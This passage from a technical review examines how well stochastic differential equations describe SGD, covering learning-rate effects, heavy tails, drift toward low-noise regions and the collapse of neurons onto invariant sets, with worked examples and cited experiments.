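The diffusion term in the SDE contains only the first part. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the omitted part is of the same order in η as the first.

Label noise makes the consequences easy to calculate. With label errors ε of variance v, the one-weight update becomes

u′ = (1 − ηx²)u + ηxε.

Squaring this and averaging, with the average of x⁴ equal to 3, gives a rule for the variance V of u around the target:

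V′ = (1 − 2η + 3η²)V + η²v.

The term 3η² combines 2η² from gradient noise and η² from the squared mean gradient. The long-run variance of SGD is ηv/(2 − 3η), while the SDE gives ηv/(2 − 2η). At η = 1/2 the true variance is twice what the SDE predicts. Between η = 2/3 and η = 1 the SDE predicts a finite variance, but the variance of SGD grows without limit. Ignashin and colleagues derived the same mismatch for a general quadratic loss whose curvature varies between batches.

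A proposed correction adds the squared gradient to the diffusion term, which restores the correct variance. But the modified equation remains random even when every step uses all the data, which makes gradient descent deterministic. The correction therefore matches averages without describing the path any better.

The error occurs even when the noise has constant strength. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the discrete update exactly near a minimum of curvature k. For constant noise, the true variance is 1/(1 − ηk/2) times the continuous-time value. This factor is 2 at ηk = 1 and 10 at ηk = 1.8, and the weights diverge at ηk = 2. Momentum increases the variance but reduces this error. With μ = 0.9 and ηk = 1, the factor is 1.36 instead of 2.

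### Why large batches break the scaling rule

The missing term also limits the linear scaling rule, which engineers use to spread training over many processors. Under this rule, they multiply the learning rate by κ whenever they multiply the batch size by κ. This leaves η/B, and hence the SDE, unchanged, so training should follow the same course in κ times fewer steps.

Li and colleagues worked out where the rule must fail for networks with normalization layers. In such a network, doubling the weights before a normalization layer has no effect on the output. The loss is constant in that direction, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step therefore lengthens the weight vector, adding η² times the squared norm of the batch gradient to its squared length. Weight decay, a small pull toward zero of strength λ, shortens it again. Let R be the average squared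 length once the two effects balance, G the average squared norm of the full gradient and N the total variance of the batch gradient. For a small weight decay,

2λR ≈ η(G + N) for SGD, but 2λR = ηN for the SDE.

The two can agree closely only if N is much larger than G. Increasing the batch size reduces N but not G, so the condition must fail once the batch is large enough.

The same reasoning gives a limit for the scaling rule. If the learning rate and batch size both grow by more than a factor of C²(1 + N/G), then R, G or the rescaled N must change by more than a factor of C. The team found that C² = 2 worked well in practice. For a run with batches of 100 and N/G = 4, that value would limit the scaling rule to batches of at most 1,000.

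For PreResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, measurements from small-batch runs predicted that the rule would break down at a batch size of 1,024. At that size, SVAG did converge to a different training curve from SGD's. Li and colleagues report that when the rule breaks in this way, SGD gets worse while the SDE continues to do well. An analysis based on the SDE would therefore overestimate how well SGD performs with large batches.

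### Random multipliers and heavy tails

The variance of the one-weight model does not show how irregularly the weight moves. At η = 1/2, the multiplier 1 − ηx² lies between −1 and 1 when |x| is below 2, so the weight moves closer to the target, apart from the label noise. About 4.6% of examples have |x| above 2. An example with x = 3 has a multiplier of −3.5, which moves the weight to the other side of the target and 3.5 times as far away. When several such examples occur in quick succession, their effects multiply.

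This leads to a power law. Write A for the multiplier and suppose that, in the long run, the chance that |u| exceeds a large value z is cz^(−α). So far out the label noise hardly matters, and |u′| is approximately |A||u|. The chance that |u′| exceeds z is then the average over A of c(z/|A|)^(−α), which equals cz^(−α) times the average of |A|^α. In the long run the distribution no longer changes from one step to the next, so

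E|A|^α = 1.

The solution for η = 1/2 is α ≈ 2.90, so the variance is finite but the average of |u|³ is infinite. Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, ran this recursion for ten million steps and estimated an exponent of 2.95 ± 0.06. A statistical test on that much data still could not rule out a log-normal tail, which falls off faster than any power law. The derivation is therefore better evidence for the power law than the simulation is.

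An SDE with constant noise gives a normal distribution and misses these excursions. The Itô equation with multiplicative noise produces a power law with exponent 1 + 1/η. At η = 1/2 this is 3, which is close to the true value, but the agreement is partly luck. At η = 0.1 the SDE gives 11, whereas solving E|A|^α = 1 gives about 17, so the SDE can overstate rare events even at a modest learning rate. It also gives a power law even when the inputs are so small that ηx² never exceeds 2. In that case the multiplier never exceeds 1 in size, and Hodgkinson and Mahoney show that the true tail falls off exponentially or faster if the label noise has light tails.

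Larger steps, smaller batches and more varied data generally make the tails heavier. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, with settings chosen so that SGD only just settled into a stable distribution, the fitted exponent was 0.446, low enough to make even the mean infinite. The theoretical upper bound on that exponent was 22, so with many weights the theory establishes that the tail is heavy but gives only a loose bound on how heavy.

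Hodgkinson and Mahoney argue that these excursions help SGD to explore. They simulated a wavy one-dimensional loss with three kinds of noise. Heavy-tailed additive noise and multiplicative noise both moved the weight easily between valleys, but the weight stayed closer to the valley bottoms with multiplicative noise. That is a plausible advantage, though one dimension is a poor guide to a loss landscape with millions of weights.

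### Jumps and anomalous diffusion

In the recursion above, repeated multiplication produces heavy tails from ordinary noise. The noise itself can also consist of rare, large shocks, and then Brownian motion may be the wrong limit even for tiny steps. Suppose one step is split into l smaller ones, each with 1/l of the variance. Every small step could be a push of ±1/√l, or a fraction 1/l of them could be pushes of ±1 and the rest zero. Both cases have the same mean and variance. As l grows, the first tends to Brownian motion and the second to a process with jumps, which is an example of a Lévy process.

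Li and colleagues give an example in which the scaling rule works perfectly but the SDE is wrong. The gradient on each example is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, whatever the weights are. After T examples, SGD under the scaling rule has moved by −η times a Poisson number with mean T, for every batch size. The SDE predicts a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. For T = 1, SGD has a 37% chance of not moving and never moves in the wrong direction, whereas the SDE gives a 16% chance of moving in the wrong direction. The success of the scaling rule therefore doesn't prove that the SDE is accurate. SVAG avoids jumps because it combines two batches so that the skewness and other higher-order features of the noise shrink as l grows.

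Şimşekli and colleagues concluded that real gradients do have such shocks and proposed modeling SGD as a Lévy process with heavy-tailed jumps. Such a process is a form of anomalous diffusion, in which the typical squared distance does not grow in proportion to time. Li and colleagues proved that the estimator behind this conclusion can classify normal noise as heavy-tailed if the noise is correlated across weights. They also found that the noise in their own image networks had finite variance, so the case for jumps in image networks is weak. The question is still open for language models because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, another group measured the gradient noise of BERT and found that the estimated variance was still changing after ten million samples.

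Ignashin and colleagues assume independent batches and a noise covariance roughly proportional to curvature. The variance then levels off in steep directions, but in nearly flat ones, which matter most to the choice among minimisers, it grows in proportion to η² times the number of steps, as in ordinary diffusion. They measured a clear separation between the two kinds of direction in image and language networks. If each example instead appears once per epoch, the noise along a flat direction largely cancels by the end of the epoch, so the variance should grow more slowly.

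### Many weights instead of small steps

The SDE can be accurate at large steps if the model has many weights. In linear regression with d independent, normally distributed inputs, batches of one example and no label noise, the squared full gradient is |u|², where u is now the vector of errors in the weights, and the total variance of the gradient noise is (d + 1)|u|². The ratio N/G is therefore 2 for a single weight but 1,001 for a thousand. The mean squared error falls as long as η is below 2/(d + 2) for SGD and below 2/(d + 1) for the SDE. With d = 1, these limits are 2/3 and 1, as in the one-weight model, but with a thousand weights they differ by only 0.1%, because the squared gradient that the SDE omits is negligible even at the largest usable step.

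*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a non-linear way of writing the same regression. In a diagonal linear network, each input's coefficient is a product of two weights or a difference of two squared weights, and SGD tends to find sparse solutions. The paper's equation, homogenized SGD, becomes accurate as d grows while the step size stays at a fixed fraction of the largest stable value. Over any fixed number of updates per input, the error in quantities such as the loss and the average curvature shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d. The randomness in these quantities also disappears, so the loss follows a single deterministic curve. In simulations with a thousand inputs, the equation stayed accurate even at step sizes too large for SGD to converge.

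The team also compared homogenized SGD with the older SDE in a network with 100 inputs, five of which mattered. After 2,000 updates, the older equation's error in the loss grew with the step size, and homogenized SGD was more accurate at large steps. This comparison is less persuasive than the theorem. In homogenized SGD the step size multiplies both the drift and the noise, whereas in the older equation its square root multiplies only the noise. If the step size is constant, rescaling time turns one equation exactly into the other. Any difference between the two curves must therefore come from how the simulation matched their time scales or from numerical error.

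The theorem adds a reason to trust the SDE at a practical step size. It assumes normally distributed, uncorrelated inputs, a fresh example for every update, and weights that stay bounded. Its time horizon is still finite, so it doesn't cover a slow drift along a manifold of minimisers that takes longer as the step size shrinks.

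## A flat loss with uneven noise: the drift toward quiet regions

Along a manifold of minimisers the gradient on all the data is zero, but the gradients on individual batches need not be. John Wentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that SGD drifts toward places where these batch gradients vary least. The argument needs only a rearrangement of the Fokker–Planck equation. In Itô's reading, the flow of probability in one dimension is J = f p − ∂(Dp)/∂x, and expanding the derivative gives

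J = (f − D′) p − D ∂p/∂x.

The last term is ordinary diffusion. In the rest, −D′ appears next to the true drift f and has the same effect on the flow, so it acts like a push toward lower noise. With many weights, D is a matrix and its divergence replaces D′. Since D = ηΣ/(2B) for SGD, Wentworth's formula for the extra term is

−(η/2B) ∇·Σ(θ).

For example, if D is equal in all directions and grows in proportion to one coordinate, this term is a constant push toward smaller values of that coordinate.

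Wentworth compares this to a grain of pollen in water that is warmer at one end. In the warm water, molecules hit the grain hard, and it moves quickly until it happens to enter cooler water. There it moves slowly and takes longer to leave, so it spends more of its time in the cool part. Wentworth suspected that modular networks have low gradient noise, but admitted to having little evidence about which networks do.

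### The objection from a pile of rocks

Steven Byrnes objected in a comment on the post that the same reasoning fails for air in a pile of rocks. At a uniform temperature, thermodynamics requires the air in the gaps to be as dense as the air in the rest of the room. The reasoning would imply denser air in the gaps, because molecules that wander deep into the pile have trouble getting out. Byrnes suggested that uneven diffusion concentrates particles only when it results from uneven temperature, and wondered whether it matters if the noise is evaluated at the start or the end of a step.

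It does matter, as a walker on a row of sites shows. In the model from Wentworth's reply, the walker leaves each site k at a rate λₖ and is equally likely to go left or right. In the steady state, the flows between neighbouring sites balance, so pₖλₖ = pₖ₋₁λₖ₋₁, where pₖ is the probability that the walker is at site k. The time it spends at a site is therefore inversely proportional to the rate at which it leaves. The site where a step starts sets the rate, which corresponds to the Itô interpretation.

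The rates can also belong to the links between sites. Ronceray uses a chain of three sites with one slow link and one fast link. Let the walker cross the slow link at rate 1 and the fast link at rate 4, in either direction. Traffic across each link balances only if all three sites are equally occupied, even though a walker in the middle leaves by the fast link four times out of five. This is the anti-Itô case, and it describes the air in the rocks. Tupper and Yang's fixed discs were like a two-dimensional rock pile, and the particle spent time in each region in proportion to its free area. A cubic metre of the pile, rocks included, holds less air than a cubic metre of the room, although air diffuses more slowly in the pile.

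The low-mass drift of Hottovy, Wehr and Volpe, −kTγ′/γ², still holds if the temperature T varies as well as the friction γ, so it settles the case of the pollen grain. When we insert it into the steady state of the Itô equation, the friction cancels and leaves p ∝ 1/T. In this idealised model, water at 330 kelvin therefore holds about 9% fewer grains than the same volume at 300 kelvin. D differs by much more than that because warm water is also less viscous, but viscosity doesn't affect where the grains gather. Byrnes was right that uneven diffusion isn't enough to make the grains gather, and Wentworth was right about the part of the effect that comes from temperature.

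SGD is on Wentworth's side of this distinction, since the size of its random step depends only on the starting point. Devauchelle, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamics of bouncing grains*, studied a physical system with the same property. They tracked a few grains of sand at a time on a vibrating plastic disk with a soft patch. A grain's jump depends on the surface it takes off from, not the surface it lands on. Grains that took off from the patch bounced faster and farther, and the patch had fewer grains per unit area. The density matched 1/D without any adjustable parameter, whereas the rule for the rock pile predicts a uniform density.

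### The average step, the flow and the time spent

Despite the word "drift", a weight on a flat loss does not move toward the quiet side on average. The two earlier examples with losses +θ²/2 and −θ²/2 have a flat total. If SGD draws them independently with η = 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, and the noise vanishes at θ = 0. Starting from θ = 1, the mean of θ is exactly 1 after any number of steps. But after 1,000 steps the median is 0.0066, and about 95% of runs are closer to zero than when they started. A few runs with very large θ keep the mean at 1.

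Wentworth pointed out in the comments that uneven noise makes a move to the quiet side more likely than not, without shifting the average position. Similarly, a gambler who always stakes everything on favourable bets is almost sure to go broke, even though the expected winnings grow.

The extra term −D′ describes the flow of probability. If many runs are spread evenly over a flat stretch of loss, half of those at each point step left and half step right, but those on the noisy side take longer steps. More runs therefore cross each point from the noisy side than from the quiet side, although no run has a preferred direction. The net flow is −D′p at first, and runs continue to accumulate in the quiet region until Dp is the same everywhere.

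In a closed region, this balance makes the time spent in each place proportional to 1/D, as in the box with a quiet and a noisy half. If the region has no boundary, there may be no steady state. Devauchelle and colleagues simulated walkers on a line where D varies as 1 − 0.9 sin(2πx), which is lowest at x = 0.25. The walkers' average position on the whole line did not change, but their average position within a single period, from 0 to 1, moved from 0.5 to 0.322 as they gathered around the minimum.

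The same distinction matters when measuring the drift from recorded training runs. Ronceray shows that the average step at a given place depends on whether each step is assigned to its start, middle or end. For runs spread evenly over a flat loss, his formulas give averages of 0, −D′ and −2D′ per unit of time, respectively. Once the runs reach a steady state in a closed region, all three averages are zero. The average by starting point is SGD's true mean step, and the average by midpoint is the flow per run.

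### Two wells of equal depth

When the loss is not flat, its slope competes with the uneven noise. For one weight with drift −L′ in reading a, the resting density is p ∝ exp(−Φ), where

Φ(x) = ∫ (L′/D) dx + (1 − a) ln D.

The integral adds up the slope of the loss divided by the noise at each point. The choice of reading affects only the logarithm. Making the learning rate ten times smaller makes the integral ten times larger but changes ln D only by a constant, so at small learning rates the slope dominates wherever the loss isn't flat.

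In *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021) derived such an effective potential for SGD with many weights. Their formula requires that no probability circulates in the steady state and that every direction has noise. A network with more weights than training examples has no noise in some directions, so for that case they add artificial noise and a penalty on large weights.

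Consider two wells of equal depth and curvature, separated by a barrier of height 1. Let D be 0.1 in one well and 0.2 in the other, changing at the top of the barrier. The climb out of the quiet well contributes 1/0.1 = 10 to Φ, and the climb out of the noisy well contributes 1/0.2 = 5. The difference of 5 favours the quiet well by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The logarithm contributes a factor of D^(a−1) to the density at the bottom of each well. The weight fluctuates there over a width proportional to √D, so the prefactor for each well's total probability is D^(a−1/2). The last column of the table gives the result for two flat stretches of equal length with the same two values of D.

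| Reading | Exponential factor | Prefactor | Time in quiet well relative to noisy well | The same ratio on a flat loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itô (a = 0) | 148 | 1.41 | 210 | 2 |
| Stratonovich (a = 1/2) | 148 | 1 | 148 | 1.41 |
| anti-Itô (a = 1) | 148 | 0.71 | 105 | 1 |

With the two wells, the choice of reading hardly matters, because the weight spends about 99% of its time in the quiet well under every reading. On a flat loss, the reading determines whether the weight spends more time in some regions than in others. Choosing the wrong reading would therefore matter most along a manifold of minimisers, where the loss is flat.

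This result depends on SGD's drift being only the slope of the loss. In thermal equilibrium the drift is also proportional to D, which removes D from the exponent. Moreno, Barci and González Arenas (2019), in *State dependent diffusion in a bistable potential*, analysed two symmetric wells with such a drift. In one of their examples the noise is 1.5 times as strong at the bottom of each well as at the top of the barrier. Their weak-noise formula gives escape 2.25 times as fast as under uniform noise of the barrier-top strength in Itô's reading, 1.5 times as fast in Stratonovich's and equally fast in the anti-Itô reading. Simulations with 80,000 runs supported their theory. The choice of reading is therefore important even between wells when the drift is also proportional to D, which SGD's drift is not.

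### How long it takes to change wells

A ratio of 210 describes a run that has crossed the barrier many times, and crossing can be slow. For uniform noise and a barrier of height h, the classic formula due to the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives an escape rate of

(√(k₁k₂)/2π) exp(−h/D),

where k₁ and k₂ are the curvatures at the bottom of the well and the top of the barrier. Set both to 1 and adjust the formula for the change in D at the top. A weight then takes about 800 units of time to leave the noisy well and about 167,000 to leave the quiet one. At a learning rate of 0.01 that is 80,000 steps and 17 million steps. A run that starts in the noisy well may well move to the quiet one during training, while a run that starts in the quiet well will probably stay there. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that SGD may be too slow to reach the steady state their analysis assumes.

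Noise on the slope out of a well affects which well is favoured more than noise at the bottom does. The physicist Rolf Landauer pointed this out for a particle heated unevenly, and it is now called the blowtorch effect. *Effect of Landauer's blowtorch on the equilibration rate in a bistable potential* explains that heating a spot between the bottom of a well and the top of the barrier changes how likely the particle is to be in each well, even though it rarely visits that spot. Suppose both climbs have height 1, and D is 0.1 everywhere except on the upper half of one climb, where it is 0.2. The climbs then contribute 10 and 7.5 to the exponent, so the well with the uniformly quiet slope is favoured by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. This factor is the same under any reading of the stochastic equation because the bottoms are equally quiet. Measuring gradient noise only at the solutions would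 therefore not reveal the preference.

*SGD Understood through Probability Current*, a later forum post, applied a similar calculation to two minima of the same depth, one twice as wide as the other. Stretching every example's loss horizontally by a factor of two halves the slope and divides the variance of the gradient by four. The climb is also twice as long, so the integral becomes four times as large. If the integral is 5 for the narrow well, it is 20 for the wide one, and the wide well is favoured by a factor of e¹⁵, or more than three million. Uniform noise would favour it only by a factor of two. Almost all of the preference for the wide minimum in this model therefore comes from the lower noise on its slopes.

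The post's simulations confirmed the equation for descent without noise and for spreading without descent. The calculation became unstable when the author applied it to the original two-minimum problem, so the preference for low noise remained untested there.

### Where the noise disappears

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, another forum post, reports experiments on small models whose output is the input multiplied by a polynomial in one or two weights. The training answers contain random errors. One model has a sharp minimum and a degenerate one, around which the loss is flatter than a parabola. At a large enough learning rate, nearly all runs left the sharp minimum for the degenerate one. Moving the minima further apart raised the barrier between them but also made the sharp minimum sharper, and runs then escaped it more easily.

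In these models, if label noise is negligible, doubling the error everywhere makes the slope of the loss four times as large and the variance of the gradient sixteen times as large. The integral of L′/D therefore falls to a quarter of its previous value, even though the barrier is higher.

The experiments with two weights qualify Wentworth's claim. Each had a line of minimisers with one point that was more degenerate than the rest. In one version, the batch noise could push the weights off the line, and the slope there carried them toward the more degenerate point, so they reached it in a zigzag. In the other version, the runs stopped near the line and came no closer to that point, although no barrier blocked them.

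The chain rule explains the difference. If the model's output is ux and the correct answer is zero plus a random error, the gradient at u = 0 is random and keeps the weight moving. If the output is u²x, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by 2u, so every batch gives a gradient of exactly zero at u = 0. Weights that reach a point where every batch gradient is zero stay there, even if a better point is nearby. These models are very small, but they show that SGD's tendency to drift toward low noise doesn't mean it searches for the lowest noise.

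Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, address this problem of access for larger models by describing late training as diffusion through a porous medium. In their account, SGD settles into a modified Bayesian posterior. The standard posterior weights each setting by how well it explains the data, and the modification accounts for which regions SGD can reach. They report experimental support from several models and datasets.

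In the one-weight model without label noise, the noise vanishes at the target. For batches of one example, D is ηu², where u is the distance from the target. The formula for the resting density then gives |u|^(−2−1/η). The area under this curve near zero is infinite, so no spread-out steady state exists, and the weight settles at the target.

*Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type Part II* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) studied the same collapse around a manifold of minimisers, assuming noise that is equal in all directions and has variance proportional to the loss. Above a threshold learning rate, a spread-out steady-state distribution can exist. As the learning rate falls to the threshold, this distribution collapses onto the manifold but still gives more weight to some minimisers than others.

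If the loss curves in two directions away from the manifold, the density at the threshold is inversely proportional to the arithmetic–geometric mean of the two curvatures, which is the limit of repeatedly replacing two numbers with their average and the square root of their product. This mean is about 26 for curvatures of 1 and 100, and 10 for curvatures of 10 and 10, so the density is 2.6 times higher at the evenly curved minimiser. Under weak uniform noise, the density would be the same at both because it depends only on the product of the curvatures. Wojtowytsch expects that at very small learning rates SGD converges to a minimiser near its starting point, though this has not been proved for the continuous model.

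## A single neuron near zero: noise that switches units off

Gradient noise that vanishes at one point can draw a weight to that point even if the loss pushes the weight away from it. The simplest equation with this property is geometric Brownian motion,

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dW.

Here θ is a weight close to zero, μ is the rate at which the loss pushes it away from zero (or toward zero, if μ is negative), and ζ is the strength of the noise relative to the weight. Both terms are zero at θ = 0, so a weight that is exactly zero stays there.

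Take θ > 0. In Itô's reading, the logarithm of θ acquires an extra drift of ½(ζθ)² × (−1/θ²) = −ζ²/2, which gives

d(ln θ) = (μ − ζ²/2) dt + ζ dW.

Because the noise in this equation has constant strength, its total effect grows only as the square root of time, while the effect of the drift grows in proportion to time. The weight therefore shrinks to zero whenever μ < ζ²/2. Smith's population model is the same equation, and the population died out in Itô's reading because its growth rate was below this threshold.

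Under reading a, the conversion rule adds aζ²θ to the drift in Itô's form, so ln θ grows at the rate μ + (a − ½)ζ². In Stratonovich's reading this rate is μ, and the noise does not affect the direction. In the anti-Itô reading it is μ + ζ²/2, and the noise can drive a weight out of a minimum. Only in Itô's reading can noise pull a weight to zero against an outward force.

### The same result without an SDE

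Close to such a point, one step of SGD multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the weight converges to zero exactly when

E ln|1 − ηh| < 0.

For a small learning rate, the left side is approximately −ηE[h] − ½η²E[h²]. If the average curvature is negative, so that zero is a maximum or a saddle of the loss, SGD still converges there once η exceeds −2E[h]/E[h²]. The Itô equation gives nearly the same condition, but with the variance of h in place of E[h²], because it omits the squared mean gradient.

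*SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper, gives an extreme example in which η = 1 and the curvature takes two values with equal probability. If these are 1 and −2, the average curvature is −½, so the average loss has a maximum at zero. Each step either sets the weight to exactly zero or triples it. After ten steps the weight is zero in all but one run in 1,024. In that run the weight has grown by a factor of 59,049, so the average over all runs has grown 58-fold.

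At η = 0.8 the two multipliers are 0.2 and 2.6. Their product is 0.52, so the weight roughly halves every two steps, and the team's 2,000 simulated runs gathered at the maximum. The team then added a fourth-power term to the loss, which creates minima at ±0.71. Many runs started close to these minima, but none settled in either. For these curvatures the maximum attracts SGD only for learning rates between 0.5 and 1.28. Below this range the slope pushes the weight away from the maximum. Above it the steps are so large that the weight diverges, whereas the SDE has no such upper limit.

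### A double well with empty minima

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, worked out a continuous version with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)². It has minima at ±√μ and a maximum at zero, and the noise is again proportional to θ:

dθ = (μθ − θ³) dt + ζθ dW.

For this equation D = ζ²θ²/2. The formula for the resting density in Itô's reading, (1/D) exp(∫ f/D dθ), then gives, for positive θ,

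p ∝ θ^(2μ/ζ² − 2) exp(−θ²/ζ²).

As the noise grows from zero, the peak of this density moves inward from √μ to √(μ − ζ²), and it reaches zero at ζ = √μ. The density can still describe a spread-out steady state as long as the area under it is finite, which requires the exponent of θ to exceed −1. At ζ = √(2μ) the exponent reaches −1, and from there on every run ends at the maximum. This is the same threshold as μ = ζ²/2 for geometric Brownian motion. (The exponent in the paper's printed formula contains a slip, but the threshold given there is correct.)

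The exponent under reading a is 2μ/ζ² + 2a − 2. The table compares the three readings for μ = 1.5 and ζ = 2.5.

| Reading | Growth rate of ln θ near zero | Density near zero | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itô (a = 0) | −1.6 | θ^(−1.52), infinite area | collapse to zero |
| Stratonovich (a = 1/2) | +1.5 | θ^(−0.52), finite area | frequent visits near zero, no collapse |
| anti-Itô (a = 1) | +4.6 | θ^(0.48) | density falls to zero at the maximum |

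In Stratonovich's reading, the exponent is 2μ/ζ² − 1, which stays above −1 for any amount of noise, so the weight never collapses. The choice of reading hardly mattered with two ordinary wells, because at low noise the slope of the loss outweighed the logarithm of D. Near a point where the noise vanishes, the slope is proportional to θ and D to θ². The integral of slope over D is therefore also a logarithm, so the slope no longer dominates and the choice of reading matters.

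Chen and colleagues simulated the Itô equation with μ = 1.5 at 50 noise strengths, running it 10,000 times at each. The share of runs within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero rose abruptly near the predicted noise strength, ζ = √3 ≈ 1.73.

### Silent neurons and identical neurons

Neural networks contain many places where the noise vanishes like this. Chen and colleagues call a set of weight settings invariant if SGD can never leave it once inside, whatever the learning rate, batch size or choice of batches.

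Each hidden neuron has one such set. Suppose the neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function (the rule that turns its summed input into an output) gives zero for zero, as ReLU, tanh and GELU do. The gradient for the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero. The gradient for the incoming weights and bias is proportional to the outgoing weights, which are also zero. So no example can change any of these parameters, and the neuron's output stays zero. If only the outgoing weights were zero, the neuron would still produce an output, and the next batch could make those weights nonzero again.

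Another invariant set contains the parameter settings where two neurons in the same layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Every example gives the two neurons the same gradient, so they remain identical, and together they do no more than one neuron with doubled outgoing weights. The gradients match because swapping the neurons doesn't change what the network computes, so at a setting that the swap leaves unchanged, the gradient can't have a component that separates them. A layer of 512 neurons has 512 sets in which one neuron is silent and 130,816 in which a pair is identical.

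Chen and colleagues call an invariant set attractive if runs that start close enough to it stay close with a probability as near to 1 as one likes. For a single weight that is zero on the set, the condition is

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

This is the earlier threshold with μ = −L″(0) and ζ² = D″(0). D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a higher ratio allows SGD to settle on a steeper maximum.

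Real neurons have many weights, and this weakens the attraction. Noise along the line from the current weights to the set reduces the typical distance, but noise at right angles to that line moves the weights farther away. The noise lowers the average logarithm of the distance, and so attracts the weights, only if more than half of its variance lies along the line. Noise of equal strength in three or more directions perpendicular to the set would push the weights outward. The theorem for many weights includes both effects, but its condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is hard to check for a whole network.

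### When one neuron goes silent

The condition is easy to check for a neuron with one incoming weight w₁ and one outgoing weight w₂. Near zero a smooth activation function is close to a straight line. If its slope is 1, the network computes w₁w₂x. One example with input x and target y then changes the weights by

w₁′ = w₁ + ηxy w₂, w₂′ = w₂ + ηxy w₁.

The sum w₁ + w₂ is therefore multiplied by 1 + ηxy and the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 − ηxy. If x and y are positively correlated, the sum normally grows and the neuron learns. Now add label noise with variance ζ² (ζ has this meaning from here on). The neuron goes silent if

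ηζ²/2 > |mean of xy| / mean of x².

The right side is the steepness of the best straight line through the data, so the condition compares signal with noise. Chen and colleagues simulated 1,000 such neurons at each noise level, and the collapse began at about the predicted level.

Examples with conflicting signs of xy have the same effect as label noise. Let xy be 1 for half the examples and −0.9 for the other half. The mean is 0.05, so there is something to learn, but with batches of one example the sum shrinks when (1 + η)(1 − 0.9η) is below 1, which is true when η exceeds 1/9. With batches of two, the threshold rises to about 0.22. If xy is positive for every example, the multiplier always exceeds 1 and the neuron can't switch off from a small starting value.

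Ziyin and colleagues used a one-neuron network to test whether SGD prefers flat minima. The sharp minimum, with a largest curvature of 7.7, generalised well, while the flat one, with a largest curvature of 3.0, generalised badly. With a larger learning rate, SGD moved from either minimum to the saddle at zero, which improved performance on new data for runs that started in the flat minimum. A theory based on average squared distances predicts that SGD would instead move from the sharp minimum to the flat one.

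### Counting neurons in image classifiers

To find out whether larger networks collapse in this way, Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, because ReLU has an additional symmetry that would complicate the count. In each layer they first removed the vanishing neurons, those with incoming and outgoing weights below 10% of the layer's largest norm. They then compared the remaining neurons by the distance

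2|wᵢ − wⱼ|² / (|wᵢ|² + |wⱼ|²),

where w lists all the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron. The distance is 0 for identical neurons and about 2 for unrelated ones. Neurons within 0.1 of each other went into the same group, and the number of groups was the number of independent neurons.

Some layers showed almost no collapse, with distances concentrated near 2. Others contained large groups of nearly identical neurons, and neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons after 100,000 steps. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent neurons dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that much of the added width went unused.

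The experiment doesn't establish that noise caused this. The team trained with momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. Momentum makes a learning rate of 0.1 act like 1.0, so over 100,000 steps weight decay alone would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by a factor of e⁵⁰. At a learning rate of 0.001, the factor would be only about 1.6. A higher learning rate therefore strengthens weight decay, which can switch off weak neurons and erase small differences between similar ones even without noise. Training on the full dataset at every step, with the same weight decay, would separate the two causes.

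In another experiment, the team kept the learning rate fixed for a million steps and replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones. More wrong labels led to fewer independent neurons. Weight decay acted for the same time in every run, so this is better evidence that noise has an effect. However, wrong labels also weaken the signal that opposes weight decay.

The effect of batch size fits the theory less well. Smaller batches should act like higher learning rates, but at a fixed learning rate of 0.02, the number of independent neurons changed irregularly with batch size. Chen and colleagues conjecture that sampling without replacement and the random alterations of the images are responsible. Sampling without replacement can't explain it in the one-weight model, because an epoch multiplies the weight by the product of all the factors 1 − ηh, regardless of their order. If it does contribute,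 it would have to do so through interactions between many weights.

Ziyin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum, at a constant learning rate and with randomly changed labels. The number of near-zero weights depended on both the learning rate and the label noise. Under strong noise, the network performed best on new images when it was close to the boundary where collapse begins.

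### Why a late drop in the learning rate helps

Engineers often train at a high learning rate and then lower it. Chen and colleagues trained both image classifiers at 0.1 and lowered the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, yet the runs with a later drop ended with higher test accuracy. These runs also had fewer independent neurons when the rate dropped, so the networks had kept changing after their accuracy levelled off.

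Chen and colleagues explain this with a linear model. A "teacher", which is a fixed matrix, produces outputs with random errors, and a "student" with two layers of weights learns from them. Any matrix is a sum of modes, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern with a certain strength, called the singular value. The analysis assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the student's initial weights and the noise line up with the modes in the data, and that the two layers start with equal weights. Each mode then evolves separately. If s is its strength in the training data and w the student's weight for it in each layer, then

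dw = (s − w²)w dt + √η ζw dW.

This is the double well again, with s in place of μ and √η ζ in place of ζ. The student therefore never learns a mode with

s < ηζ²/2.

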